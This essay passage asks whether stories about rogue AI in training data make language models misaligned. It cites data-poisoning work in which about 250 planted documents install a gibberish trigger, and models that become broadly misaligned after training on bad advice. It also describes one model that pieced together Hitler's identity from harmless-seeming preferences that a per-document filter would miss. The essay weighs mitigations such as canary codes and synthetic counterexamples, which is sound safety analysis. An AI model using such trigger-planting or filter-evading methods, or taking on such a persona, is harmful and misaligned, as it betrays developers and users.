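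But small amounts of text can sometimes matter. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could make a model of any size they tested produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. This is a good reason not to judge a story's influence only by its share of the training data, although web stories aren't designed to plant a secret trigger, and changing a model's general character is a different task.

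Martin Randall, one of Turner's commenters, tried to imagine a world in which writing these stories had been a mistake. If training on unfiltered human text almost never causes misalignment, the stories are harmless. If such text is dangerous in many ways, people need to know that, and they can't find out without discussing misaligned AI. The stories are a mistake only if human text is safe apart from the parts about misaligned AI, and in that case *2001* had already made it unsafe. This is a good argument against blaming the whole genre, but it doesn't quite excuse each new story, since adding more harmful text could still do a little more harm.

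Hiding a story is also difficult. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request, and people copy and quote popular pages. A public dataset already contains tens of thousands of LessWrong posts, and Tice and colleagues used it when they built their filter. If Branwen had blocked search engines as well, as the nervous reader wanted, fewer people would have found the story, but models could still have learned the plot from the comments.

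An easier option is to label each story with a unique code, as researchers often do with test questions, so that developers can find every copy and leave it out of the training data. Human readers can ignore the code, but it works only if developers look for it. A label that just says "fiction" would probably not help, since Anthropic's stories were obviously fictional and still changed the model. In Branwen's story, HQU knows that the page about Clippy is fiction but still suspects that it might be Clippy itself.

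Leaving such stories out of the training data wouldn't be enough to make a model safe. When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on bad medical or financial advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including those trained without stories about rogue AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned Adolf Hitler's preferences, such as his favourite soup and composer, and began to identify as him. A filter that checks one document at a time would have missed this, because each preference was harmless on its own.

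Authors could also change their plots so that the AI considers a takeover and decides against it. The experiments suggest that models would benefit from reading such stories, but they may be weaker warnings to people because the danger never arrives. Developers don't need authors to change their plots, because they can generate counterexamples themselves and choose when in training the model reads them. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens, and at that rate a counterexample as long as the Clippy story would cost about half a cent.
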